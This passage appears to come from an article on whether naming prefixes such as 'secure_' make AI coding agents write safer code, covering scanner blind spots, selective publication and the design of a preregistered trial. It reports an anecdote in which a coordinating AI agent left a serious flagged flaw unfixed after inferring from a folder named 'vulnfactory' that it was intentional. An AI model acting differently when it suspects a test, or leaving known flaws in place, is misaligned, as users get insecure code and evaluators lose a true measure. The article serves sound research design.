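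The improvement has several possible causes. In early 2023, GitHub announced a filter that targets hardcoded passwords, SQL injection and unsafe file paths. The second team also used a newer version of CodeQL, which could not run some of the original custom checks, and removed duplicates more strictly. An effect of names measured on one version of Copilot could vary just as much from task to task on the next version.

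### Scanners and unpublished results

The choice of security test can create or hide an effect. Amplifying, which published Ong and Vikati's work, reports that the scanners Bandit and Semgrep found no issues in the agents' code, while tests on the running applications exposed real bugs. If two prefixes led to different numbers of those bugs, a study that used only the scanners would miss the difference.

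Scanners can also produce a false effect. If a prefix makes an agent write the same insecure operation in a form that the scanner doesn't detect, the scanner reports fewer vulnerabilities even though the program is just as easy to attack.

Researchers must also choose whether to count attempts that produce code a scanner can't read. With Codex and the small model Nemotron 3 Nano, Chang and colleagues found the intended flaw in 11% of all attempts, but in 55% of the attempts whose output the scanners could analyse. Both figures are correct, so a researcher who picks one after seeing the results can make the attack look weak or strong.

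Selective publication has a similar effect across a field. Suppose 20 teams each test a prefix that does nothing, using the 5% threshold. The chance that at least one team finds a significant effect is 64%. If only teams with significant results publish, readers will see any false positives but none of the null results. Some null results on related questions have appeared, including those for swapping industry terms in *SecDrift* and for the harmful instruction files that Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller tested. Nobody knows how many small naming experiments have gone unreported.

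### A trial that would settle the matter

A convincing trial would test whether a prefix produces safer programs, rather than whether it produces more security features. The researchers would preregister it, which means publishing the main outcome, the comparisons and the rules for excluding data before they run anything. They would then give agents the same tasks under five conditions:

| Condition | Example of a starting function | Purpose |
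|---|---|---|
| No prefix | `create_record` | Baseline |
| Security prefix | `secure_create_record` | The effect in question |
| Neutral prefix | `amber_create_record` | Shows whether any ordinary word has the same effect |
| Nonsense prefix | `qavu_create_record` | Shows whether unfamiliar text has the same effect |
| No prefix, with a request for secure code | `create_record` | Shows whether the trial can detect a known effect |

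The starting functions should have nothing to do with users or logins, so that the prefix is not effectively a request for passwords. The main outcome would be the share of programs that both work and withstand a set of attacks. The tests should reach each program through its web interface, so that they do not depend on identifier names.

The number of programs depends on the smallest effect worth finding. Suppose 25% of programs are vulnerable in one group and 40% in the other. Call these shares *p₁* and *p₂*, and their average *p̄*. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the two-sided 5% level (a power of 80%), each group needs:

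$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2} \approx 152$$

The value 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and 0.84 from the 80% power. With 25 programs per group, as in most of the 2021 comparisons, the chance of detecting the same difference would be about 20%. Detecting a smaller difference, 25% versus 30%, would take about 1,250 programs per group.

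The same calculation applies to a rise from 25% to 40% in the share of programs that both work and are secure. This 15-point gain is slightly less than the smallest gain Wu and colleagues saw in the three models that clearly benefited from a request for secure code. A trial of this size could therefore show whether a prefix works about as well as that request.

The 152 programs have to be independent, so the researchers should use many tasks instead of repeating a few. Running 16 tasks ten times each would produce 160 programs per group. But if two programs for the same task had a correlation of 0.5 in whether they are vulnerable, the 160 programs would provide only as much information as about 29 independent ones (160 / (1 + 9 × 0.5)).

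A better plan would be to build 160 different tasks once under each condition. With three models from different companies, this makes 2,400 programs. Using the same tasks in every condition also means that differences in difficulty affect all conditions alike.

A study that aims to show that the meaning of `secure_` matters should find that the prefix outperforms all three controls (no prefix, the neutral prefix and the nonsense prefix). If outperforming any one of them counted as success, there would be three chances of a false positive, and correcting for this would raise the requirement to about 203 programs per group.

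The agents should not be able to tell that they are in an experiment. Contrast Security's *Contaminated by Design* describes a test in which three AI reviewers correctly flagged a serious flaw, but the agent coordinating them decided not to fix it. Its reasoning described the flaw as intentional, given the specification and the research purpose of the project. The researchers traced this to a folder named `vulnfactory`. After they renamed it `work`, later runs fixed the flaw. Contrast Security, which sells software for protecting applications, doesn't say how many runs it did, so the evidence is anecdotal. It is still a good reason to use plain folder names and to check error messages for clues that the agents are in an experiment.

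Reviewers should not know which condition each program came from either. The researchers could remove every prefix from the code before review. They should also use fixed model versions where companies offer them, and run the conditions in random order so that an unannounced update doesn't affect only one group.

Afterwards, a second team should repeat the trial with its own tasks. If 25% of programs in the first trial were working and secure both with `secure_` and with no prefix, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −9 to +9 percentage points for each model. This would rule out an effect as large as the one Wu and colleagues found for a request in those three models, but not a small one.
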